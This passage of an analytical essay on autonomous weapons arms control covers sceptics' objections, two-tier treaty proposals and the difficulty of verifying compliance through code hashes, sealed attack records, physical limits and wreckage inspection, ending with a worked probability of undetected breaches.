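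Good evidence supports the sceptics' claim about motives. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert cites a January 2026 memo in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the removal of bureaucratic barriers to military AI, and a Russian diplomat's remark in 2023 that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different" from human control. Hiebert calls it "magical thinking" to expect such powers to give up a technology that serves their interests, but still wants middle powers to write a code of conduct now and keep it ready for when the major powers see its value. The American vote of 2024 gives that plan some support, since the US government has changed its mind once and could do so again.

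The sceptics also argue only against a ban, while many states favour a two-tier treaty. As Bruun and colleagues describe it, this treaty would prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully and put limits on the rest. Owners could keep Phalanx and Patriot, so the sceptics' premise that they won't give up useful weapons is much less relevant. The objection about checking compliance applies to both kinds of treaty.

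### One drone, two programs

Suppose a treaty prohibits munitions that attack without an operator's approval. Inspectors visit Arland on Monday, examine its 900 loitering munitions and find that every one requires approval. On Tuesday a technician loads the update that removes the requirement without visibly changing the munitions.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and seal containers. For autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) considering intrusive inspections, limits on physical characteristics, rules about observable behaviour and restrictions on computing hardware. Each would catch some breaches but has a serious gap.

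Inspectors could examine the weapons' code. They would test an approved version and calculate its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the file. On later visits they would check that the software on a sample of munitions had the same hash. An owner would object that the code reveals what its weapons look for, which an enemy could use to hide from or deceive them. Testing is also incomplete, because nobody can try a neural network on every possible scene. And the hash check covers only the software installed on the day of the visit, so Arland could restore the approved version before an announced inspection.

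*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes checking attacks instead of stockpiles. They wrote it for a group of academics that campaigns against such weapons. In outline, an armed force would store a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered in each attack, and file a hash of the record with a treaty organisation. If another state later questioned the attack, the organisation could ask for the record and use the hash to check that nobody had changed it.

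This would protect secrets well, because the organisation would hold only the hashes until somebody raised a complaint. But a hash proves only that a record hasn't changed, not that it was true to begin with. Arland could program its munitions to write "operator approved" after every attack. Investigators might catch some lies by comparing the record with other evidence. For example, a claim of last-second approval would be plainly false for a drone without an antenna or cable, like the one in Zaporizhzhia. Arland could also file nothing for attacks it wanted to hide, so the organisation would need an independent list of attacks to compare with the records.

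Physical limits are easier to inspect. A treaty could restrict how long a munition may loiter or forbid designs with no communications link. But the parts of an autonomous weapon have permitted uses. The V2U's computer could be there only for navigation, and its modem would satisfy a rule that required a link. A ban on such computers would also block the permitted uses, and armies that face jamming would refuse it. Export controls on chips have the same drawback, and the American-designed modules in Russian drones show how easily small parts get past them.

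Investigators could instead examine wreckage after a suspected breach. In Zaporizhzhia they reportedly found unencrypted code with a list of target types, which is better evidence than most inspections would yield. But this method works only after an attack and only if someone recovers the wreckage, and it may stop working once manufacturers encrypt the memory. The attacked state usually holds the wreckage, so a treaty would need to give neutral experts the right to examine it.

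Some arms control advocates answer that a treaty can work without much checking. The mine treaty relies mainly on its members' own reports, and its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines. But an army can't restore a mine it has destroyed, whereas Arland could delete its autonomous mode and reinstall it in an afternoon. Members can also leave openly, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they fear Russia.

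A rule about use would be easier to enforce than a rule about possession, because an attack leaves witnesses, debris and sometimes data. Even so, forecasters should be careful about what silence means. If investigators notice one breach in ten, and each with the same independent chance, the probability that they miss all of ten breaches is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If investigators had an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each breach of a treaty, there would be about a one in three chance that ten breaches would all go unnoticed. It would take 29 breaches to give investigators a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one. Compliance forecasters have to predict how many breaches will happen and, separately, how many anyone will be able to prove.
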